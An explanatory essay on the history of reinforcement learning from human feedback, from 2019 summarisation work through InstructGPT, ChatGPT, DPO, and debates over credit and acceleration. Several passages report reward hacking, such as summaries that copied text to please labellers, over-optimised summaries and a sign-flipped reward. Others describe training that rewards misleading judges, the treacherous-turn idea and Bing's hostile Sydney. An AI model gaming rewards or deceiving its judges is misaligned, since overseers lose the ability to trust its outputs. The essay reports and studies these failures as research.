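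Summarising went worse, despite high scores. After training on 60,000 human choices, the models wrote summaries that labellers preferred to ones written by people 96 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 84 per cent on news articles. But the models were mostly copying. On Reddit posts, 71 per cent of their sentences came whole from the source, and on news articles 98 per cent did. Labellers preferred an even simpler method to the models, taking the first three sentences of the text.

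Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for the copying. The first was that they had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each of the two datasets, they found 26 and 29 accurate, compared with 6 out of 30 on each for the original model. But accuracy doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. The researchers suspected that labellers were looking for copied text because it was a quick way to check a summary. If so, OpenAI had found the same weakness with the robot gripper in 2017.

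The labels were noisy. When choosing the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time and with the labellers about 40 per cent of the time. Random guessing would give 25 per cent agreement.

Part of the trouble came from following the 2017 design closely. People judged new text from the model throughout training, and the system kept retraining the reward model on their answers. This worked better for summaries than collecting all the answers beforehand, though the researchers warned that chance differences between runs might explain the improvement. The timing made no difference for style. But a bug in any part of the system stopped everything, and by the time the researchers spotted a careless labeller, some of that person's answers had already gone into training. They decided to collect answers in large batches in future.

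They also reported an accident. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish. But it also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing fluently while it was trained toward the lowest possible score. Because labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model learned to write nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it had finished.

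### 2020: better labels and better summaries

Irving left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. The next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), addressed the problems of the previous one. It concentrated on Reddit posts, where copying the opening sentences does not produce a good summary. It used models in the style of GPT-3, OpenAI's next language model, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

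They made three main changes to the procedure:

- They began with supervised fine-tuning, training the model to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. RL started from this model, and the penalty now measured drift away from it.
- They sent comparisons to labellers in large batches and retrained between batches.
- They trained the labellers carefully, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers.

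Labellers now agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, slightly more than researchers agreed with one another. This figure is not directly comparable with the 2019 one, because people were choosing between two summaries instead of four, so random guesses would agree half the time.

The results were much stronger. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that had only imitated the users' summaries. Part of the advantage came from the feedback models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference by about 5 percentage points, but labellers still preferred the larger feedback model's summaries about 65 per cent of the time. That model also summarised news articles well without any training on them.

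Stiennon and colleagues then tested the effect of training a model too heavily to raise the reward model's scores. They varied the strength of the drift penalty and asked people to judge the summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the scores kept rising while people's opinions fell, and eventually the reward model gave higher scores to summaries that people liked less. By keeping the model close to text that the reward model can score accurately, the drift penalty guards against the reward hacking that Christiano and colleagues had seen in Pong.

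The method had become expensive. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter model by RL took about 320 GPU-days (one graphics processor running for 320 days), compared with about one day for an Atari game in 2017. Labellers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons. Because of the cost, the researchers did not collect an equal quantity of high-quality summaries for a model to imitate, so their experiments do not show how much of the gain came from RL and how much from the extra human effort.

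### From summaries to ChatGPT

Christiano recalled that the 2020 method seemed ready for use in products. Some of the team began that work, which Ryan Lowe came to lead as a separate group. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 and Leike took over his team. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) came out of the product work, and Christiano and Leike were both coauthors. It describes InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI made by further training GPT-3.

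GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of a web page, not to do what a user asks. OpenAI's customers mostly wanted it to write, brainstorm and answer questions, so the researchers had to teach it to follow any kind of instruction, not only to summarise. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the models in three steps.

1. Contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some written by the contractors.
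2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings, covering about 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters.
3. RL trained the model from step 1 to score well on the reward model, using about 31,000 customer prompts and no further human labels.

Ranking answers yields more comparisons for each answer read than making a single choice does. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. But these comparisons overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers treated them as separate evidence. They therefore processed all the comparisons for a prompt together.

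Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time. They still preferred it 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples. Labellers also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full-size GPT-3. They preferred InstructGPT to a model that had gone through step 1 alone about 73 per cent of the time, which suggests that the comparisons and RL added a good deal to imitation.

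The labellers who made these judgements came from the same kind of pool as the trainers, so they might simply have been rewarding their own tastes. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also asked people who had supplied no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The training also made the models worse at some standard language tests, such as answering questions about a passage and translating French. Mixing some of the original next-word training into the RL step prevented most of this decline.

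OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. Trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and later ranked alternative replies from the model. OpenAI did not publish a paper with the numbers, so the InstructGPT paper remains the best detailed guide to how it trained ChatGPT. People still disagree about how much RLHF contributed to the chatbot's success.

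John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, led ChatGPT's creation, according to Dwarkesh Patel's introduction to their interview, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. He was also the lead author of the papers on TRPO, the algorithm Christiano and colleagues had used for their robots, and on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler successor that OpenAI published in July 2017. All three language papers used PPO.

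### What survived from 2017

The table compares the 2017 method with the versions in the three language papers.

| | 2017, games and robots | 2019, GPT-2 | 2020, summaries | 2022, InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people do | Pick the better of two clips | Pick the best of four texts | Pick the better of two summaries | Rank four to nine answers |
| Formula for their choices | Bradley–Terry | Same, with four options | Bradley–Terry | Bradley–Terry |
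| Separate reward model | Yes, an average of three | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Starting point | Untrained network | Pretrained model | Pretrained model | Pretrained model |
| Supervised fine-tuning first | No | For style tasks, on books; tested for summaries | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty for drifting | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| When people judge | Throughout training | Throughout, or all beforehand | In large batches | In batches, mostly before RL |
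| RL algorithm | A2C and TRPO | PPO | PPO | PPO |

Researchers tried alternatives to the parts of the 2017 method they kept. Before settling on having labellers choose among texts, Ziegler and colleagues asked them to rate each text from 1 to 10. Good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model changed. The team also tried several times to combine the reward model and the language model in one network. These attempts failed because the team had at most 60,000 human judgements to train the reward model but 2 million episodes to train the language model.

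The biggest change from the 2017 method is when people give feedback. In 2017, collecting all the comparisons at the beginning had led to the endless Pong volleys. For InstructGPT, most of the comparisons were between outputs from models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. This probably worked because the drift penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text that people have already judged. An Atari agent has to move far from its initial behavior, because it starts by pressing buttons at random.

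Text also simplified the learning problem. The clips that people compared in 2017 usually started from different situations, so a person might prefer one because its agent had started in a better position. People labelling text compare answers to the same prompt. The 2017 reward model had to give a reward at every step of a long game, while the language versions give one reward for a whole answer, after which the episode ends.

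Later researchers removed still more of the 2017 design. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presents a method, known as DPO, that needs neither a separate reward model nor RL. The idea follows from the penalty formula above. For a given reward, the best possible model under that formula is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when a person compares two answers to the same prompt, because the comparison depends only on the difference between their rewards. The language model's probabilities can therefore replace the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the model can be trained on the comparisons with ordinary supervised learning. In its inventors' experiments, DPO matched or beat PPO on summaries and short dialogues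 and was much simpler to run. DPO keeps the comparisons and the formula from the 2017 paper, along with the drift penalty, which came from elsewhere.

### Did OpenAI scale up language models for the sake of feedback?

Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic, a rival AI company, in 2021. In a filmed conversation between Anthropic's co-founders, recorded in 2023 or later, he described RLHF on language models as "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the earlier ones "weren't smart enough". If he is right, the 2017 paper supplied a method for training chatbots and also gave OpenAI a reason to build larger language models.

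Some evidence from the time supports him. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation with people about human values. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that year that debate, amplification and similar plans needed natural language because people use it to communicate complex ideas.

But "the whole reason" is too strong, even by Amodei's own accounts. He told Patel that he had gradually come to believe in scaling between 2014 and 2017, starting with speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu, before he had worked on human feedback. In the Anthropic conversation, another co-founder gave a different safety motive, and Amodei agreed: forecasting AI trends would help people take the team and its concerns seriously. Radford also had his own reasons for building GPT-1, which was a general advance in language processing.

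The experiments also suggest that human feedback worked better with larger models but did not need the largest ones. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for doubling the number of comparisons. But a model with 774 million parameters was enough for the style tasks, and an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion beat the full-size GPT-3. The need for a better language model than the 2017 LSTM can help explain why OpenAI built GPT-2, but not why it went on to build a model with 175 billion parameters.

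## Is it rightly called the origin of RLHF?

Many later authors call the 2017 paper the origin of RLHF. It did start the work that led to ChatGPT, but it was not the first to train an agent on human judgements or to use comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues said at the time. Whether the label fits also depends on the definition of RLHF, because some definitions cover only language models, which the 2017 experiments did not use.

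### How the credit grew

Before RLHF became famous, writers on interactive learning treated the paper as one method among several. *Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing* (2019), about teaching an agent with hand gestures, describes TAMER, then calls the 2017 method "another interesting approach" but criticizes the long lag between a person's feedback and the agent's learning. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) lists the 2017 paper in a table of more than a dozen studies, starting with Knox and Stone's 2009 work.

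OpenAI's researchers gave the 2017 paper a larger role in March 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues wrote that RLHF was "originally developed" for simulated robots and Atari games, citing that paper and its 2018 follow-up. Christiano and Leike worked on both the 2017 and 2022 papers, so this is partly the inventors' account of their own work. The passage does not mention Akrour's group, although Christiano and colleagues had said in 2017 that they were following that group's basic approach. Ouyang and colleagues may have meant only the deep-learning version, but a reader new to the subject would not know that.

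In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) wrote more cautiously that Christiano and colleagues "popularized" the method that is now standard, and played a key role in drawing deep RL researchers to learning from feedback. Co-author Dorsa Sadigh had worked on learning from comparisons since at least 2017, so the group knew the older research at first hand.

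Some recent papers give the 2017 paper more credit than the evidence supports. *RLNVR* (2025) calls Christiano and colleagues the pioneers of RLHF and credits them with the insight that people are better at comparing two options than at scoring them. Akrour's group had used comparisons years earlier, and the 2017 experiments supported the insight on the robot tasks but not consistently on Atari. Kuwata et al. (2026), in *Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization*, write that Christiano and colleagues "introduced this approach".

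Pages for general readers make the plainest claims. Outcome School's *What is Deep RL from Human Preferences?* calls the paper "the origin of RLHF, the technique behind ChatGPT". IBM's *What is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)?* attributes the paper to OpenAI alone and credits it with introducing PPO, but half of its authors worked on it at DeepMind, and it used A2C and TRPO. These examples are too few to show how common each way of crediting the paper is.

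The paper's most easily documented formal recognition is 15th place in Paper Digest's *Most Influential NEURIPS 2017 Paper* (2026), a ranking based on citations rather than a jury's decision. NeurIPS gives its Test of Time award, for lasting influence, to papers about ten years old, so papers from 2017 would normally be considered for it in 2027.

### From "human preferences" to "human feedback"

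In the 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues came close to the later name with "reinforcement learning from actual human feedback", but they were describing other people's work, namely TAMER and the experiments of Pilarski's and MacGlashan's groups. "Actual" probably distinguishes these from the work of Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, who used answers from a statistical model. For their own work, Christiano and colleagues used "human preferences" in the title and "human feedback" freely in the text.

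For several years, researchers had no settled name for the subject. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which builds on TAMER, uses the heading "Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward". The OpenAI team that applied the method to language models kept "human preferences" in the title of its 2019 paper, and Stiennon and colleagues switched to "human feedback" in 2020.

In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) notes that early researchers also regularly used the term "reinforcement learning from human preferences". He credits the 2019 paper with formalising much of the other vocabulary, such as talk of learning reward models.

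The abbreviation RLHF was in use by March 2022, when it appeared in a paper by Ouyang and colleagues with citations to the 2017 and 2020 papers. OpenAI used both the full name and the abbreviation in its announcement of ChatGPT that November, which brought them to a much larger audience.

Replacing "preferences" with "feedback" widened the term to cover ratings as well as comparisons. "Reinforcement learning from human preferences" would have fitted Akrour's work and the 2017 paper better than it fitted TAMER, but "human feedback" fits all three. The name that made the 2017 paper famous therefore also strengthened the case for calling its predecessors the origin of RLHF.

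### Earlier and later candidates

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines RLHF broadly, as RL in which a person defines the objective and keeps refining it during training. By this definition, RLHF began well before 2017. Lambert starts his history with TAMER, which he considers one of the first papers with an approach similar to modern RLHF. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* starts with Cobot, a software agent that Charles Isbell and others built for an online text-based world. Cobot learned from rewards and punishments from people there, so its setting was closer to a chatbot's than any Atari game is.

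TAMER's focus on immediate reward, which Christiano and colleagues objected to, matters much less for chatbots. Lambert explains that RLHF for language models usually treats a whole answer as one action, so there is no later reward to ignore. In that respect, chatbot training is closer to TAMER than to the 2017 Atari runs.

Casper and colleagues define RLHF as combining three processes: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising a policy. Akrour's group had already combined all three on small problems, so the 2017 paper is the origin only if the definition also requires scale. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) does something similar. It describes RLHF as learning a reward function for "high-dimensional" environments, cites Christiano and colleagues for it, and refers to older preference-based methods as "prior to RLHF".

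That is a reasonable place to put the origin. Nobody could have trained a chatbot with a weighted sum of hand-coded features, so replacing the features with a neural network made the later work possible. But that choice makes the paper the origin of one version of the method, and someone who regards scaling up as routine engineering, as Reviewer 2 did, will put the origin earlier.

Defining RLHF in terms of language models puts its origin later than 2017. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* describes it as using RL methods to optimise a language model directly with human feedback. Taken literally, this excludes the 2017 paper's backflips and Atari games, so the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues has a better claim. If RLHF means the three-step recipe that begins with supervised fine-tuning, the 2020 summarisation paper and the 2022 InstructGPT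 paper have a better claim still.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) blurs these versions by citing the 2017 paper for RLHF as people use it to train language models, and it describes the feedback as collected offline, before RL begins. Christiano and colleagues had advised against collecting it all beforehand. They deserve credit for the general approach, but the offline procedure came from work on language models.

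Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge the influence of separate language research that used human feedback as a reward in dialogue, translation and story generation. The oldest of the papers they cite from this research dates from 2016.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, add another candidate for the origin of the language branch, the 2018 research plan by Leike and colleagues on learned reward models. They also trace the ideas behind RLHF much further back. The *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 advised people to weigh how good or bad an outcome is together with its probability. Jeremy Bentham argued that everything in life could be weighed, and Frank Ramsey made such ideas quantitative in 1931. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later showed under what conditions the expected value of a single number can represent a person's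 preferences. In 1957, Richard Bellman published the equation that RL algorithms use to estimate long-run reward one step at a time.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick were looking more for the assumptions RLHF inherited than for its inventor. Minimizing a machine's energy use is a goal with a definite optimum, but people's preferences change over time, differ between people and depend on how the options are presented. A reward model still turns them into one score. If "origin" means the source of these assumptions, their account is right, but it is compatible with the claim that a particular group built the first working system in 2017.

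Part of the 2017 method comes directly from psychology. Christiano and colleagues noted that their formula for predicting choices is a special case of the Luce–Shepard choice rule, which psychologists developed in the 1950s. The link to economics is looser. Casper and colleagues trace RLHF to revealed preference theory, in which economists infer what people want from how they behave, but that theory fits inverse RL better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes RLHF from inverse RL because RLHF learns a reward from people's judgements and then trains a system on it, rather than trying to explain observed behaviour. A contractor who picks the better of two clips is stating an opinion and gives up nothing by choosing, so economists would usually call this a stated preference.

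### What remains of the method in 2026

Human comparisons are now one part of post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. Lambert divides it into three kinds of method. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model the format of questions and answers, preference training shapes its style, and RL on verifiable rewards improves it at tasks with answers that software can check. He is well informed but not neutral, since he has built models with all three and helped coin the term for the third.

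Developers have three main alternatives to the original procedure:

- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) has another AI model judge the answers in place of people.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model when an automatic checker, such as a software test or a maths grader, accepts its answer.

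RLAIF can keep both the comparisons and the reward model. It resembles the synthetic feedback in the 2017 paper, except that a program generated that feedback from the true reward, whereas an AI judge may be wrong about what people want.

RLVR drops both the comparisons and the learned reward model. It is used for the kind of problem that Christiano and colleagues set aside, where someone can write a rule that scores success, as a game designer does. According to Real Python's *reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)*, RLVR has become the dominant method for training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, says preferences are still needed to decide which of two poems is better, which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder.

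Published recipes roughly show the proportions. Lambert gives the figures for Tülu 3, an openly documented model, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Comparisons | Automatically checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 13,000 prompts | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | None |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | About 1 million examples | About 1 million pairs | About 10,000 prompts |
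| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | Over 100,000 reasoning samples at first, about 800,000 samples later | Preference reward models in the last stage | The main RL stage, and part of the last |

Tülu 3's million pairs are about 180 times as many as one Atari game needed in 2017, so the number of comparisons has grown even as other methods have been added. The cost has grown too, from about $36 to label one Atari run, according to the 2017 paper, to the data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million that Lambert says open groups could not afford. Many of those groups doubted in 2023 that they needed RLHF, but later they adopted DPO and trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 supplied the judgements.

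Some newer recipes have no separate stage for comparisons. Lambert describes one that Xiaomi documented for its MiMo-V2-Flash model, in which developers train several specialist models, mostly with more fine-tuning and RL, and then train a final model from all of them. Kimi K3 was trained from nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 from more than ten. Preferences may still be used to train a specialist. But leading companies no longer publish full details, so outsiders can't tell how many human comparisons go into ChatGPT or Claude.

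Surveys still give RLHF a prominent place. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call it "a central framework" for aligning language models with human preferences, and treat DPO, AI feedback and verifiable rewards as later developments. A textbook chapter in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise teaches Bradley–Terry reward models before DPO and its variants. This is compatible with Lambert's description of RLHF as "just one piece of post-training", because he counts everything developers do after pretraining, while these works mainly discuss how to match preferences.

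Lambert also argues for a less direct line of descent. He expects people to see RLHF as the step that led companies to invest in RL for large language models, and says that the newer methods rely heavily on its infrastructure and ideas. This is plausible, since the software for RLVR also generates answers, scores them and updates the model. On this view, DeepSeek R1's main training stage also descends from the 2017 paper, although its rewards did not come from people comparing answers.

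## Did it advance alignment, or mainly AI products?

Christiano and colleagues presented the 2017 paper as safety research, but most people know its method, RLHF, through OpenAI's commercial product ChatGPT. In late January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Some of them believed that RLHF had done more to speed up AI than to make it safe. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued with Christiano in the comments, and the two estimated how many weeks earlier AGI would arrive because of ChatGPT.

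### Christiano's defence

Christiano started from his view, held since 2015, that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, judge its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and then train it to take the actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions of this to have problems. People may find the consequences hard to evaluate, and a capable system might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers, which safety researchers call a treacherous turn. RLHF is one of these simple versions, so he was not claiming that it solves alignment.

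Before 2017, however, most machine-learning researchers he talked to had the more mundane objection that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in what might go wrong later. The 2017 paper showed that it could be practical, at least for simulated robots and Atari games.

Christiano argued that researchers can do little about the harder problems until someone has built the basic solution. In his view, few people will listen to the claim that RLHF would fail in some speculative way if nobody has built it or seen the failure, and building it also shows researchers which problems are real. The 2017 project supports this on a small scale, because researchers found the endless Pong volleys and the gripper that only seemed to hold its object when they trained agents on learned rewards.

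He also pointed out that debate between AI systems, a more ambitious proposal, uses the same parts. So does recursive reward modelling, in which people judge difficult work with help from AI systems already trained on simpler tasks. Both require a system to learn a reward from an overseer whose time is scarce. He also valued practical experience with RLHF. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, often dismissed alignment plans as too complicated to work, but Christiano thought some of them were not much more complicated than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human judges.

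Christiano had several answers to the charge that RLHF hastens dangerous AI. He thought it had so far made little difference to AI companies' profits, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that other people would have built it once it mattered more. He expected safety researchers to account for only a small part of AI progress, because they were a small group and were not trying to speed it up. He also argued that holding RLHF back would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would be more abrupt once they realized their mistake. He preferred a world in which training a transformative system costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion, because companies that already spend heavily have less room to scale up suddenly.

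In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He put the acceleration at a few tenths of a per cent, and thought it might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He called both figures wild guesses, but they are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days.

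Christiano wrote that progress on RLHF is not automatically progress on alignment, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. By that standard, a project that only makes a chatbot more pleasant would not count. He was most interested in failures too rare or dangerous to train on directly, questions whose answers human judges can't check, and models that seem to have information they don't give their users.

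### Habryka's $10 billion

Habryka doubted that RLHF was unimportant to profits, given ChatGPT's recent success. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3 and deserved most of the credit for that success. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and he guessed this equaled about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more powerful.

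Christiano thought Habryka was giving ChatGPT too much credit for AI investment. The existence of OpenAI, the decisions of Google's managers, the surprising effectiveness of transformers and the training of GPT-3 had also affected investment. If each got as much credit as ChatGPT, he argued, together they would explain far more variation in AI investment than there was.

Habryka then explained his estimate. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google. He guessed that good and bad years differed by about half of that, and that new products such as ChatGPT accounted for about half of the difference, or $50 billion to $125 billion. An effect of $10 billion would be 8 to 20 per cent of that amount, which seemed reasonable to him for the most successful AI product so far. He later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact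 by half, after a report that it had reached about 100 million monthly users in two months.

Christiano accepted that $10 billion was plausible on so broad a definition of investment, because it added only 2 to 5 per cent. He also corrected his own objection, noting that the variances of independent causes add up, not the sizes of their effects. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, its variance is $100^2 = 10{,}000$ in units of billions squared. A cause that moves investment up or down by $10 billion contributes $10^2 = 100$, so a hundred such causes would account for all the variance, although their effects would total $1,000 billion if they all moved investment in the same direction.

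Another commenter added that causes can overlap. If neither of two founders would have started a company alone, each is responsible for all of it. ChatGPT may be similar, because it depended on RLHF, transformers and large-scale pretraining, and crediting one need not reduce the credit for the others.

The weakest part of Habryka's calculation is the total. One participant worked out that if four large technology companies each invested $50 billion, each would be paying for about 55,000 people to work on AI, when their workforces numbered roughly 100,000 to 200,000. They guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion combined. Habryka derived his range from the total, so a smaller total would shrink the range in proportion.

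### Would someone else have built it?

Habryka saw little sign that RLHF was inevitable. He said a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT (it was closer to two and a half), and that no other lab focused on AI capabilities had set up its own RLHF process. He left out Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He also found the defence inconsistent, because some of the people who now called RLHF inevitable had earlier justified working on it by saying it might not happen without them.

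Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to build RLHF. He saw value in doing it early, before it mattered commercially, so that safety researchers could move on to the next problem. As evidence that others would have built it, he pointed to John Schulman, an RL specialist and ChatGPT's lead developer. Christiano thought Schulman would have turned to language models after GPT-3 anyway and built RLHF or something just as good. Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had convinced him that it would speed up commercial AI. Habryka wanted examples of RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano had not influenced. Christiano doubted that Schulman would have avoided RLHF, because Schulman wanted to make useful things.

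Some evidence from before ChatGPT comes from *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a blog post written soon after OpenAI published InstructGPT. It recommended the work even to "purely capabilities focused folks", because OpenAI's small model had done as well as the full-size GPT-3. Habryka was therefore right that the method's commercial value was visible by then. Christiano was right that other laboratories had a reason to adopt it, but that reason came from his former team's published results. The post does not show that anyone would have developed RLHF independently.

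Another critic argued in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that if others would have built RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they would not have, it did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano answered that most contributions to science and engineering make something happen sooner, and that this matters a great deal. He added that the size of any harm from his work still had to be compared with the benefits.

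But if the work made RLHF arrive sooner, the harm arrived sooner along with the benefits. Christiano's position therefore depends on timing. Safety researchers could start learning from RLHF immediately, while companies could profit from it only once language models were good enough to sell, and by then others would have been ready to build RLHF. This argument is coherent, but Christiano weakened it by conceding that most of the research meant to follow RLHF had not worked well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only on later models. Safety researchers could therefore have waited. He had expected debate and related methods to become interesting on models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and he was wrong by a factor of about 100. As a result, the early start brought less alignment research than he had hoped.

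### Could imitation have done the job?

Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about whether supervised fine-tuning could have replaced RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. He attributed its success to being trained to talk to users, being easy for anyone to try, and arriving when the public had not noticed how much language models had improved. Habryka thought RLHF gave developers much finer control, especially over the offensive or controversial answers that he believed had made earlier chatbots fail. Christiano attributed those failures to weaker underlying models.

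The best comparison available was between two models OpenAI offered to developers. It trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 with RL on a reward model. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them. One commenter who used the models most days found the improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002 much clearer than that from 002 to 003. Another had found 002 unconvincing in conversation and noticed a big change on the day ChatGPT came out.

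This comparison can't show what would have happened without human feedback. According to one participant, OpenAI had fine-tuned 002 on the answers human reviewers rated highest, so it also learned from human judgements, but without a reward model. OpenAI may also have trained the two models on different data. The InstructGPT experiments were better controlled, and their labellers clearly preferred RLHF to imitation alone, but it is unclear how much of ChatGPT's popularity this explains.

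In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing, known by the internal name Sydney, which became hostile to some users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, Sydney showed what the next-best method could produce, and it was not a viable product. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it.

Sydney is a poor test. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it, and it searched the web, where Branwen noted that users were deliberately planting pages for it to find. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because it repeated itself in a way that 002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, although neither of those had gone through RLHF. Habryka agreed that poor data might be the explanation, but was sceptical enough to offer a bet. Branwen's broader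 point still helps Habryka, because a small difference on standard tests can hide a large difference in how a model behaves when people try to make it misbehave. Someone else suspected that RLHF did more to prevent bad answers than to improve good ones, which would matter a lot to a company deciding whether to release a product.

### Where the two sides ended

Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, AGI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks. He thought the extra money would go more directly into building AGI, and so count for three to five times as much as other AI investment. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had drastically changed the race between companies. Google and Microsoft particularly worried him because he considered them less careful than the existing laboratories and harder to regulate. Another commenter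 disagreed about regulation, arguing that large companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller competitors.

These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, which implies at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a similar effect without RLHF, so his figure for RLHF would be a small part of one to four weeks. The 2017 paper could account for only part of either figure, since its method needed years of further work before it could train a chatbot.

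Christiano took more seriously the accusation that people motivated by safety had helped to train large language models at all. He treated this as separate from RLHF, but the two are hard to separate if Amodei was even partly right that OpenAI scaled up its models so it could use human feedback on them.

### What better feedback can't fix

Habryka and Christiano argued mostly about speed. Casper and colleagues asked how well RLHF works for making deployed systems safe. They divided its problems into tractable ones, which better versions of RLHF could solve, and fundamental ones, which would require a method other than RLHF. The gripper that only appeared to grasp an object is a tractable problem, for example, because the judges could not see enough of the scene and a better view would help. Casper and colleagues admitted that the boundary between the two categories is soft.

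Learning from human preferences does not solve the problem of people misjudging difficult work. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. A reward model also learns what people approve of, which may differ from what benefits them, so training can reward a system for misleading the people judging it.

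Comparisons have a further weakness, which Casper and colleagues illustrate with a simple example. A judge always gives answers of type A a value of 1. The judge sees a value of 10 in 40 per cent of type B answers, but overlooks the merit of the other 60 per cent and gives them 0. On average the judge's own values are 4 for B and 1 for A, yet the judge prefers A in 60 per cent of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula from the 2017 paper, the reward model then learns

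$$\hat r(A) - \hat r(B) = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

and the system learns to produce A. A comparison records which answer is better but not by how much. Numerical ratings would avoid this mistake, but people use them less consistently, as OpenAI found when it tried them on language models.

A single reward model can't represent people who want different things. Casper and colleagues found that labellers in three studies agreed with one another or with the researchers 63 to 77 per cent of the time. Standard methods treat the remaining disagreement as noise, so the model learns the majority's preferences.

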